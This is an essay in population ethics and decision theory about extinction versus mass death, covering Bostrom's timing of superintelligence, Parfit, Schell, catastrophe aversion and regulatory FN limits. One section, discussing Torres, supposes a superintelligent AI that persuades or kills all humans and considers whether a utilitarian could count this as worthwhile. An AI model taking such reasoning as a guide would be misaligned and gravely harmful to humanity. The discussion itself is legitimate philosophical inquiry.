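Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after it (0.0007), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the acceptable risk is 19 percent. If the risk today is 50 percent, people should wait a little over nine years. About a fifth of those now alive would die in the meantime, but average life expectancy would rise from 700 years to about 910. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the acceptable risk is 69 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should launch immediately because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

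Discounting weakens that result. With a 3 percent discount rate and no change in the quality of life, Bostrom gets these waiting times:

| Risk removed by research each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | never launch | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
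| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are for high risks that research is slowly reducing. When research is fast, people don't need to wait long for it.

If superintelligence also makes life better, people should launch it earlier, but only up to a point. Once the improvement is large enough, the main concern is living to enjoy it, and making the improvement a thousand times larger has little effect on when to launch. A large enough improvement can even reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life soon.

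In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that safety research will go fastest just after someone has built an AI system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Old, ill and poor people have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch, and giving extra weight to people who are worse off makes the best launch date earlier.

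If doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait decades before developing it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is. That is a serious gap, because his model favours hurrying on the assumption that people now alive have no other way to live much longer.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to delay it might backfire. A pause, for example, might move research into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. He also leaves the impersonal perspective to later work.

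### What living people want besides more years

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom replies to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!* by accusing him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should rush towards superintelligence, and the modest one that Bostrom has only calculated what a person-affecting view implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still answerable for choosing to publish this calculation first and postponing the other one.

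Bostrom states his restriction clearly, and philosophers often work out the consequences of a view without endorsing it. But he also writes, without that restriction, that developing superintelligence is like having risky surgery for a fatal condition. The comparison leaves out what a longtermist fears most, which is that future generations will never be born, because a failed operation kills only the patient.

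Haggstrom also says that he cares about future generations, and that the model leaves out this preference. Other readers of the paper objected that people want their children to have happy lives and the world to go on. People who exist now have these wishes, so someone with a person-affecting view can count them. Such a view limits whose good matters, but their good can include more than healthy years.

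Bostrom considers what people want for their families and thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he might prefer an earlier one for hers. But this covers only relatives who are already alive, not a couple's hope for children they have not yet had or the bus driver's attachment to humanity.

Even a modest wish of this kind makes a large difference. In the earlier example, the risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances, then without discounting they could wait almost twenty years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

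Some defenders of the model doubt that the wish is even this strong, because birth rates are falling across the world and governments leave large debts to later generations. This is weak evidence of how people feel about extinction, since a couple who want only one child may still be appalled by the thought that nobody will be alive after their child dies.

Haggstrom's last complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation will lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent. The additive view can't explain this requirement by adding up lost years. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still think that a company that launched without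 asking would wrong the people it put at risk, even if they all survived and lived to be a thousand.

### A coin toss for longer lives

In 2025, before Bostrom's paper appeared, people worried about AI were already arguing that concern for the living alone would justify risking extinction on a coin toss. Suppose that everyone now alive has 40 years left, which is Bostrom's figure, and that heads gives them all 81 more years while tails kills them all today. The average is 40.5 years, slightly more than 40, so on this view the living should toss the coin, even without the promise of 1,400 years.

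If extra years are worth less to people who already have many, heads would have to bring more years to justify the coin toss. At the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, it would have to bring about 102 years instead of 80. But people who find the toss monstrous do not usually think that another twenty years would make it acceptable.

Earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. If five generations in a row had each tossed such a coin, the chance that anyone would be alive today would be one in 32. Each toss might still have been a good bet for the people who made it. A strict defender of person-affecting views can reply that we would have lost nothing, since we would never have existed. That reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must see nothing regrettable in a gamble that would probably have prevented everyone we know from being born.

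A defender could also say that people would not repeat the gamble, because those who already expected to live for 1,400 years would want more than 2,800 before they tossed the coin again. But this gives no reason to reject the first toss.

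## The view that the lost future makes the difference

People who find that coin toss monstrous may be thinking of everyone who will never be born if it comes up tails. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) treated the loss of these future people as the main reason to fear a nuclear war. He compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 percent war, a claim psychologists have since tested. But he believed that the difference between the 99 percent war and the war that kills everyone is "very much greater".

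### Peace, 99 percent and 100 percent

Parfit's reason was that civilisation is a few thousand years old, while the earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, and extinction would reduce that sum enormously. Other people see little value in a mere sum, and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction is terrible because the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit's example was non-religious moral philosophy, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. The two groups would disagree about a future in which people stayed happy for a billion years but never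 discovered or made anything new.

Parfit did not estimate how many people would live in the future. Suppose that without a war there would always be 8.2 billion people, each living about 80 years, for the next billion years. That makes roughly 100 quadrillion future lives, or 8.2 quintillion years of life. A war that kills 99 percent of people leaves 82 million survivors. If their numbers grow by 1 percent a year, the population recovers in about 460 years. By then, about 3 trillion years of life have been lost, including the 325 billion that the people killed would have lived. If the war kills the last 82 million people too, almost all of the 8.2 quintillion years are lost. On these assumptions, the last 1 percent of deaths causes about 2.8 million times as great a loss as the first 99 percent.

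Nobody knows whether humanity would last a billion years, but Parfit's ranking also holds for a much shorter future. With the same population and growth rate, the last 1 percent is the greater loss if humanity would otherwise survive for at least about 720 years.

The ranking depends on counting later lives as much as present ones. If we count each year 1 percent less than the year before, a person living a thousand years from now matters about a twenty-thousandth as much as a person today. The first 99 percent of deaths then become about 17 times as bad as the last 1 percent. Most utilitarians reject such discounting, because it is hard to see why a person's happiness should matter less merely for coming later.

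A few pages earlier, Parfit had given readers a reason to hesitate by comparing two imagined histories. In the first, people live extremely well for two thousand years, and then a hotter sun kills everyone. In the second, people live even better for two thousand years and then dig caves, where their descendants survive for many thousands of years with lives that are worth living but far less good. Parfit thought it absurd to call the second history worse. He then supposed that the surface people gave up a little so that some of the cave people could gain a lot, and repeated the trade until everyone in that history had a life that was only just good enough. Each trade looked like an improvement, so a long history of such lives seemed to be better than the short history of excellent ones.

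This is the repugnant conclusion again, with the extra people spread over time. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that avoids it and also solves the other problems about future people. So although he was confident that extinction would be an immense loss, he had no settled way to measure it.

The philosopher Owen Clifton describes a related difficulty in the abstract of a paper announced by Queen's University. A dystopia with enough people could contain more total happiness than a utopia, but only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. And if most future lives would not be worth living, the utilitarian would have to count extinction as a gain.

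### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much larger the future could be if people settled other stars. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10¹³. He supposed that computers built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then hold

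10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people

If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that computers could house people, Bostrom also supposed that 10 billion biological humans could live around each star. Each second of delay then prevents more than 10 trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overriding aim, even though the argument above seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Existential risk is the risk of events that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything we do is likely to delay settlement by only years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage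 point is worth as much as ten million years of it.

An existential catastrophe in this sense need not kill anyone. A world government that permanently prevented people from leaving the earth might qualify, even if everybody under it lived to be ninety. The utilitarian who follows Bostrom therefore has a very different concern from Morgenthau, who was concerned with what happens to the people who die.

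Bostrom did not think everyone has to accept this priority. On a person-affecting view, he wrote, sudden extinction would be a disaster roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. People who might live long enough to enjoy the new technology would also have a reason to hurry its development. He returned to this trade-off in 2026.

### Simultaneity as a route to extinction

On this view, the fact that people die together matters only if too few survive for humanity to continue. As many people die in the Ordinary Century as on the Last Day, but those in the Ordinary Century have children, who go on to have children of their own.

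In the Childless Ending, humanity loses its whole future, but no living person loses any years. If humanity would otherwise have lasted a billion years, the 330 billion years that the living lose on the Last Day are about one part in 25 million of the total loss. On this view, the Childless Ending is therefore almost exactly as bad as the Last Day.

Suppose that a sudden disaster kills half of humanity and 4.1 billion people survive. The dead lose 164 billion years of life. Even if grief, collapse and births that never happen made the loss ten times as great, it would be only a five-millionth of the loss on the Last Day. The disaster would also be far less bad than the Childless Ending, which many people would regard as a gentle way for humanity to end.

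On this view, the great increase in badness comes before the last death, when too few people are left to sustain a population. Torres gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest population that could sustain itself. Parfit's 99 percent war would leave two thousand times as many survivors as even the higher figure. But if a war left only a few hundred people who could have children, a utilitarian rescuer should save them before a million people who were too old to. That may be right in such an emergency, but the rescuer would be valuing the young survivors mainly for their descendants.

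Suddenness also matters in practice, because a slow decline towards extinction is less dangerous as long as somebody can still reverse it. If births fall for a century, people have decades to change their minds, a chance they don't have on the Last Day.

### Schell's second death

In *The Fate of the Earth*, published two years before Parfit's book, the American journalist Schell (1982) distinguished the loss of the living from the loss of the future. He asked readers to imagine a nuclear war that kills billions but spares a few million, and then a substance that sterilises everyone without harming them in any other way. Humanity might recover from the war, but the substance would end the species without shortening anyone's life. Schell called the end of humanity a "second death", distinct from the deaths of all the people in it.

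He thought extinction is bad because it destroys the common world, not because of the number of missing lives. He took the idea of a common world from Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). It consists of the institutions, cities, sciences and works of art that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. He thought that a death gets part of its meaning from happening in a world that survives. A dying man can expect that others will be at his funeral and can think about the good he did. Extinction destroys the common world along with everyone in it, so no one is left to respond to the deaths.

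Schell used the same idea to explain genocide. He called an evil radical when it also damages the world that could have responded to it, by killing the people who would have mourned the victims, punished the killers or remembered what happened. In this sense, he saw each genocide as a small extinction. He therefore shared Morgenthau's concern for the dead and Parfit's for the unborn. The common world connects these concerns, because later generations live for their own sake and also look after what earlier ones left.

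Schell considered the objection that nobody would miss humanity if it were gone. He admitted that there can be no loss without someone to suffer it. He also warned against picturing an onlooker who regrets the empty earth, because that onlooker is an imagined survivor. He answered that although people we prevent from existing can never lament it, people we allow to exist can be glad. He wrote that we should want them to be born for their own sakes, not as an audience for our work.

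Schell compared our relation to the unborn with parenthood. This attitude is attractive, and many people feel that way about future generations, but it does not defeat person-affecting views. Schell did not show that people who lack the feeling are making a mistake. A couple may know that a third child would be glad to be alive and still think they have no reason to have one.

He would not have accepted the arithmetic about quadrillions of lives, either. He thought we cannot measure humanity's worth, because every standard we might use presupposes human beings. He also feared that governments claiming to protect human survival would feel entitled to commit any crime short of extinction. A utilitarian who wants to make extinction even slightly less likely faces the same danger, since the stakes can seem to justify almost anything.

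Schell's view of the Childless Ending is mixed. He held that extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because they could not consult the future generations they would prevent from existing. But he thought his sterilised generation would suffer in a way the victims of a quick nuclear war would not, since they would spend decades watching the end approach.

### Whether the empty world is a loss

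Torres contrasts the equivalence view with further-loss views like Parfit's, on which being extinct is also bad, or deprives the world of something good. On a graph of how bad a catastrophe is as more people die, an equivalence theorist would draw a line that rises until everyone is dead and then levels off. A further-loss theorist would add a jump at extinction, which for Parfit would be far larger than the whole rise before it.

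Torres applies these views to an imagined superintelligent AI that ends humanity. If the AI persuades everyone, with honest arguments, not to have children, an equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in the result. Parfit's utilitarian would think it almost as bad as a massacre. If the AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly, the equivalence theorist's answer depends on whether Epicurus was right about death. If it kills people violently, everyone agrees that this is terrible, but the utilitarian thinks the killing is the smaller part of the loss.

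Further-loss theorists face a problem if the AI itself survives. Some of them count as "human" any descendants with at least our moral status, even machines. If the AI counts as one and goes on to have a good future, it could murder all 8.2 billion of us without causing human extinction in their sense. A utilitarian might then count only the 330 billion years of life its victims lost, and could even conclude that the murders were worthwhile if the AI's future was better than ours would have been. Torres points out that two people who both want to avoid human extinction may therefore want to save different things.

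Torres favours an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but does not think it makes extinction a minor matter. Eight billion violent deaths would be a greater horror than anyone can imagine, and people who knew that everybody was dying could not comfort each other by thinking that it was not the end of the world.

Finneron-Burns's contractualism, under which only existing people can object, limits Parfit's claim in another way. On this view, releasing Schell's sterilising substance would be wrong because it would take away a choice many people care about deeply, but the voluntary Childless Ending would wrong nobody. In a war that kills everyone, the last 82 million victims have the same complaint as the others. Finneron-Burns could therefore accept Parfit's ranking of the outcomes and still deny that killing the last 1 percent is a vastly greater wrong.

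Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, challenges the ranking itself. Humanity will die out at some time, and he argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when. But Hilda was also going to die at some time, and it still mattered that she died at 25. Lenman has to say that delaying extinction is different because the extra good years go to new people, not to someone who would otherwise have lost them. If those years still make the world better, he is wrong that the timing does not matter.

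He does think living people can reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work. This wish can be central to a good life, though it should give way if the successors would suffer badly. It gives people a reason to care whether the last 1 percent survive, because those 82 million people could remember the dead and use what they left. This reason is much more modest than Parfit's, since a few generations of successors would give most people what they want.

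### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Johann Frick thinks that humanity is valuable in itself, in addition to whatever welfare future people would enjoy. In a case that Finneron-Burns (2024) discusses in *‘Humanity’*, Frick imagines human beings continuing to exist, but with each generation starting from scratch and unaware of any earlier one. He says that the species survives but that much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Finneron-Burns suggests that the loss probably includes people's knowledge of past and future people and their connections to them.

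If those isolated generations were happy enough, a utilitarian would have nothing to regret, but Frick and Schell would, because there would be no common world. The case also matters for the variant of the Last Day in which machines raise children from stored embryos. If the machines teach the children to read and show them the libraries, much of humanity in Frick's sense continues, although none of the children knew the dead. If the machines keep them ignorant, the future may contain just as many people but very little of what Frick values.

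A value of this kind need not increase with the population. Humanity might be as worth preserving with one billion members as with eight billion. If so, killing the last 1 percent would still destroy something that killing the first 99 percent did not, but there would be no reason to call it millions of times worse.

The philosopher Fanciullo argues that views which add such a value to the welfare of future lives inevitably run into conflicts. Suppose humanity can survive only if billions of people spend their lives in such pain that they would rather not have lived. If the value of humanity outweighs their misery, we would have to sacrifice them to keep the species going. If it never outweighs misery, it seems to matter much less than its defenders suggest. Frick could reply that great suffering outweighs this value, but that it still counts when people's lives would go reasonably well,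 as they would if the people in the Childless Ending had children after all.

### What meaning adds once the future is counted

Morgenthau and Parfit both think that killing the last survivors causes a loss that killing the others did not. They would agree that Torres's disaster, which kills 10 billion people, is worse in the world where nobody survives than in the world where a billion people do. They disagree about cases where the dead lose their mourners without humanity losing its future, or the other way round.

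| Cases compared | Judged by the lost future | Judged by the meaning of the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Last Day and Ordinary Century | Last Day far worse | Last Day worse |
| Childless Ending and Ordinary Century | Childless Ending far worse | Childless Ending worse if deaths need a lasting society, otherwise almost equal |
| Scattered Sudden Million and Slow Million | equal | almost equal |
| Valley earthquake and scattered earthquake | equal | valley earthquake worse |
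| Last Day with childless survivors and Last Day with stored embryos | survivors far worse | survivors better if the dead need mourners, worse if they need heirs |

The earthquakes show most clearly that meaning matters separately from the loss of humanity's future. That future could be much the same after either earthquake, but only the valley's dead lose their language and most of the people who knew them. Parfit's admirers of art and science might also regret the loss of the language, but they would not have the same reason to regret that no one was left to tell stories about a particular woman who died.

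Some of what Morgenthau mourns is already part of the lost future. If colleagues finish the dead scientist's vaccine, the years of life it gives later patients belong to the future that Parfit counts. Adding the vaccine's whole value again, as the meaning of her death, would count it twice. The meaning view adds only that it is good for her, or good in itself, that her own work saved those patients.

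The harm of dying without meaning adds a negligible amount to a utilitarian's total for the Last Day. Suppose it is as bad for each victim as losing another 40 years of life, which is surely too high an estimate. The victims' losses would double to about 660 billion years, but the total loss would rise by only one part in 25 million.

The addition is more noticeable when humanity survives. Suppose one disaster kills half of humanity at random, another kills as many people of the same ages by wiping out whole countries, and the population recovers equally fast after both. In the second disaster, most of the dead leave nobody who knew them well. If that is as bad for each of them as losing one good year, it adds 4.1 billion years to a loss of 164 billion, or 2.5 percent. About 100 million more people dying 40 years early would add the same loss. A utilitarian who counts only future welfare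 and the lost years would miss this difference.

People who give no weight to lives that never begin would find the same proportion on the Last Day, because they don't count the quintillions of future years that would make the meaning of those deaths look trivial. For them, the loss is the 330 billion years the victims would have lived, and one more year for each victim increases it by 2.5 percent.

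## Whether deaths that come together are worse than deaths that come apart

All these comparisons treat a disaster as having already happened, but governments usually have to choose between risks before anyone knows which will come true. Some of those risks involve correlated deaths, which tend to happen together or not at all because they depend on a single cause.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has to choose between two designs for a chemical plant. With the first, slow leaks will certainly kill ten residents, though nobody can say which ten. The second won't leak, but it has a 1 percent chance of exploding and killing all 1,000. Expected fatalities are ten either way. Someone who prefers the first design shows catastrophe aversion, a preference for many small accidents over one large one when expected fatalities are equal.

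### A formula for catastrophe aversion

We can express this preference by scoring a death toll of *N* as *N* to the power *a*, and then weighting each score by its probability:

expected badness = the sum of probability × *N*ᵃ over all possible death tolls

The answer for the town depends entirely on the exponent:

| Exponent *a* | Leaks | Explosion | Explosion compared with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
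| 0.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 times as bad |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | equally bad |
| 1.2 | 15.8 | 39.8 | 2.5 times as bad |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times as bad |

With an exponent of 1, the score equals expected fatalities. With an exponent below 1, each additional death in an accident adds less to the score than the one before, so the town should prefer the explosion.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion without committing to a formula. Under its definition, one risk is more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected fatalities but its possible tolls are more spread out. Only the number of deaths counts, whether or not the victims die in the same place, at the same time or from the same cause. A catastrophe-averse person in this sense cares how likely tolls of 50 or 500 are, not only how likely it is that the whole town dies.

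The formula does not explain why harm should grow faster than the number of deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but he thought a government should deal with the larger danger first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times as much harm as losing 200 people. Under the formula with an exponent of 1.2, the larger danger is about 16 times as bad.

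Sunstein is surely right about the harm, but much of it would fall on the 100 million survivors, who would have to live without most of their doctors, farmers and engineers. The additive view already counts those losses. An exponent above 1 can therefore be a rough allowance for the harm to survivors, or it can express the belief that the deaths themselves are worse when they happen together. Anyone who uses it as a rough allowance would count the collapse of hospitals twice by adding it separately.

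### One plane or four

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which deaths that come together seem better. A family of four has to fly and can choose among four aircraft. One is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 75 percent chance that they all live and a 25 percent chance that they all die. Each person has the same chance of surviving either way. Schelling thought they should fly together, because flying separately guarantees that three of them will be left to grieve. But if the badness of an event is its death toll raised to the power of 1.2, flying together is about 32 percent worse in expectation.

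The President and Vice President of the United States travel separately so that no single crash can kill them both. Suppose, far too pessimistically, that one flight in a thousand crashes. The chance that both die is one in a thousand if they travel together and one in a million if they travel apart. Travelling apart also nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies, but the government accepts this risk to make sure somebody can take over.

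So correlation is good when we mainly want to spare survivors grief, but bad when we need survivors to carry something on. Both reasons apply to the Last Day, which is slightly less bad because nobody is left to grieve, and much worse because nobody is left to finish the vaccine or raise the next generation. Neither reason makes simultaneity matter in itself. Nobody would be left to grieve whether the family's four planes crashed in the same minute or a few minutes apart, as long as nobody heard the news in between.

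### Why equal chances spread the toll

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose two workers have to repair a leaking reactor. One plan is to send in only one of them, who will certainly die. The other is to send both in for a shorter time, each with an independent 50 percent chance of dying. There is then a 25 percent chance that both live, a 50 percent chance that one dies and a 25 percent chance that both die.

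One person dies on average under either plan. Most people would probably find it fairer to split the risk, but doing so makes the number of deaths vary. With an exponent of 1.2, splitting the risk is about 7 percent worse than sending one man to his death.

The same thing happens whenever people face independent risks. If the workers' chances of dying are *p* and *q*, they both die with probability *pq*. Now suppose *p* is the larger, and we move a small amount of risk *d* from the worker in more danger to the other:

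(*p* − *d*)(*q* + *d*) − *pq* = *d*(*p* − *q* − *d*)

The right-hand side is positive as long as the first worker stays in at least as much danger as the second, so each step towards equal chances raises the probability that both die. It raises the probability that nobody dies by the same amount, which keeps expected fatalities the same. Anyone who uses the formula and always prefers more equal chances must therefore choose an exponent below 1.

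This conflict is less serious in large groups than the two-person case suggests. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) posed a choice between one certain death in a population of any size *N* and an independent one-in-*N* risk of death for each person. With 100 people, the independent risks give a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths, and with an exponent of 1.2 on the number of deaths, they are about 13 percent worse than the certain death.

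In the town of 1,000, giving everyone an independent 1 percent risk is only about 1 percent worse than ten certain deaths, because the total will nearly always be close to ten. The explosion, which also gives everyone a 1 percent risk, is 151 percent worse. A catastrophe-averse town therefore has little reason to avoid spreading risk equally among its residents, but a strong reason to avoid a single cause that could kill many of them at once.

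Keeney assumed independent risks, which are rare in real catastrophes. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, drop that assumption. They prove that if we hold two people's individual risks fixed, raising the correlation between them is the same thing as making a double death more likely, and the same thing as making the toll more catastrophic. For the two workers with a 50 percent risk each, the probability that both die is

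0.25 + 0.25 × correlation

If two workers each have a 50 percent chance of dying and their fates are independent, the correlation is 0 and the probability that both die is 25 percent. If one explosion would kill them both, the correlation is 1 and that probability is 50 percent. The workers can also make the correlation −1 by tossing a coin and sending in the loser. Each then has an equal chance of dying, and exactly one of them dies, so the conflict between fairness and catastrophe aversion disappears.

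When risks are not independent, making them more equal can raise or lower the chance that people die together. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, two people face independent risks of death of one in two and one in four, so the chance that both die is one in eight. If a policy change gives each a risk of three in eight, the chance that both die can fall to zero, stay at one in eight or rise to three in eight, depending on how the new risks are connected. For larger groups, even knowing the correlation between every pair of people is not enough to work out how likely each possible death toll is.

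### Equal chances and equal outcomes

The coin toss treats the workers equally beforehand, but an hour later one is alive and the other is dead. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore distinguished ex ante equality, which concerns people's chances before the outcome is known, from ex post equality, which concerns what actually happens to them. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the difference with three arrangements, adapted from a 1967 example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which a coin decides who lives:

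| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Equal chances | Equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | both live | both die | yes | yes |
| Lottery | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ann dies, Ben lives | yes | no |
| Favouritism | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ann lives, Ben dies | no | no |

The expected number of deaths is one in every row, so someone who only adds up welfare is indifferent between the three arrangements. People who care about equal chances will reject favouritism, but they have no reason to choose between the lottery and shared fate. If they also care about equal outcomes, they will prefer shared fate, even though it is the most catastrophic of the three.

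In 2010, the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a way to measure this preference. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels over the possible outcomes. Suppose being alive is worth 1 and being dead 0. If Ann lives and Ben dies, their average welfare is 0.5, but someone who dislikes inequality will set the equivalent level lower. If we measure that dislike by averaging the square roots of their welfare and squaring the result, the level is 0.25. A lottery that kills exactly one of them is therefore always worth 0.25. If they share the same fate, with an equal chance that both live or both die, the average is 0.5, which is twice as good.

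This does not mean that Ann should die too once Ben is dead, since an outcome in which both die is worth nothing. But the measure reverses the catastrophe-averse verdict on the town. The leaks leave 99 percent of the residents alive, which is worth 0.99 squared, or about 0.98. The explosion is worth 0.99 on average, because there is a 99 percent chance that everybody lives. Measured this way, the certain loss of ten people is nearly twice as bad as the 1 percent chance of losing everyone.

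Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a measure in 2008 that can rank either shared fate or the lottery as better, depending on a number *e* that we have to choose. One survivor out of two is worth 1, and two survivors are worth 2 − *e*. The lottery is then worth 1 whatever *e* is, while shared fate is worth 0.9 on average if *e* is 0.2 and 1.1 if *e* is −0.2. A positive *e* suits the President and Vice President, since it matters most that one of them is left, while a negative *e* suits Schelling's family, who don't want anyone to be left alone.

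An awkward consequence of measures like these is that they can favor an option that gives everyone a lower chance of living. Suppose 100 passengers are on a sinking ship. The captain can fill the only lifeboat with 60 people chosen by lot, or attempt a repair that has a 50 percent chance of saving everyone and otherwise drowns them all. With square roots, Fleurbaey's method values the lifeboat at 0.36 and the repair at 0.5. It therefore favors the repair, although each passenger has a 60 percent chance of living if the captain uses the lifeboat and only a 50 percent chance if he attempts the repair.

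Rheinberger and Treich point out that such measures violate the Pareto principle, which holds that an option is better if it is better for everyone. A defender can reply that 40 of the passengers would agree to the lifeboat only because they don't yet know that they will lose the draw. Still, the repair saves ten fewer people on average, which is a lot to give up for equality between the living and the dead. If the passengers themselves would rather drown with their families than survive without them, we can count that preference as part of their welfare and don't need a special measure of equality.

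Under these measures, the value of reducing a danger also depends on people the danger doesn't affect. For example, how strongly Ann and Ben should prefer to share a risk could depend on how many people are alive in Australia.

Shared fate may be the strongest reason to think that the Last Day, when everyone dies, is in one respect better than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Nobody on the Last Day can complain that others were luckier. But this is a reason for preferring one risk to another. It hardly matters to a man about to die whether his neighbour will die too, unless he cares about the neighbour.

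### Limits on large accidents

Most regulators make simpler calculations. Cost–benefit analysis multiplies expected fatalities by a fixed value for each life, which was about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency when Rheinberger and Treich were writing. A regulator who does only this would see no difference between the leaks and the explosion.

Some European regulators also set two kinds of limit. One caps the yearly risk of death for any individual, which keeps people's chances from becoming too unequal. The other caps how often accidents of a given size may happen. Engineers draw this cap as a line on an FN diagram, which plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people:

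highest tolerable frequency = *k* / *N* to the power of the slope

The constant *k* sets how strict the regulator is overall, and the slope sets how much stricter the regulator is about large accidents. Accidents that kill 100 or more people must be ten times rarer than accidents that kill 10 or more if the slope is 1, and a hundred times rarer if it is 2.

British and Dutch regulators have used different slopes. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that killed 50 or more people as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually draw a line with a slope of 1 through this point. The traditional Dutch guide value for hazardous plants had a slope of 2. Dutch authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons, so the two lines did not have the same legal force.

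| Deaths in one accident | British line, slope 1 | Dutch guide value, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years |

Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which always kills the same number of people. The British limit allows the plant to cause one death per century on average, whether the accident kills ten people or 1,000. The Dutch limit allows a plant whose accident would kill 1,000 people to cause only a hundredth as many deaths on average as one whose accident would kill ten. The British slope of 1 is therefore neutral between large and small accidents, while the Dutch slope of 2 expresses strong catastrophe aversion, like an exponent of 2 in the town.

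Under a limit of this kind, the more dangerous of two plants can pass while the safer one fails. Suppose one plant can have a single kind of accident, which kills exactly 100 people once in 9,000 years. It breaks the British limit, although it causes only about one death every 90 years on average. Another plant passes because it stays just below the limit for every death toll up to 1,000, but it causes about one death every 13 years. This happens because the result depends only on the point where a plant's risk is highest compared with the limit. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits have little theoretical basis.

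We also can't simply extend a regulator's slope to the whole of humanity. With an exponent of 2, a one-in-a-billion chance of the Last Day counts as much as 67 billion separate deaths, about eight times the number of people alive. A rule that seems merely cautious for a chemical plant would then make even tiny risks of extinction outweigh the certain, separate deaths of almost everyone.

### Deaths that births can replace

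Another argument that simultaneous deaths are worse is that humanity can survive deaths spread over time. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) observes that although everyone dies eventually, "we had better not all die on the same day". When people die at different times, each generation can raise the next, and the species can last indefinitely.

Their model separates two risks. In each period, say a year, humanity goes extinct with probability *M*. If it survives, each person dies with probability *m*. They work out how much weight people should give to future consumption if the only reason to discount it is that nobody may be there to enjoy it. A purely selfish person multiplies the weight by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each year of delay, because it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

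Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself also counts what they will consume after her death. If births exactly replace deaths, ordinary mortality drops out and the yearly factor is just 1 − *M*. To see how much this matters, consider a benefit that will arrive in 100 years:

| Yearly risks | Weight for a selfish person | Weight for someone who cares equally about descendants |
|---|---|---|
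| Individual death 2.5%, extinction 0.1% | 7% | 90% |
| Individual death 5%, extinction 0.1% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Individual death 2.5%, extinction 1% | 3% | 37% |

Doubling individual mortality does not change the last column as long as births keep up, but a higher risk of extinction reduces it sharply. Growiec and Prettner also consider evolution in terms of a person's genes. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully make up for one death, and the result falls between the two columns.

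The economist Arthur Robson had already pointed out that natural selection should favour independent risks over shared ones. Suppose each winter kills half of a species on average, and the survivors double their numbers in spring. If each animal lives or dies independently, a large population will stay roughly the same size. If they all live or die together, the chance that any will be left after ten winters is only about one in a thousand, although the expected size of the population is the same.

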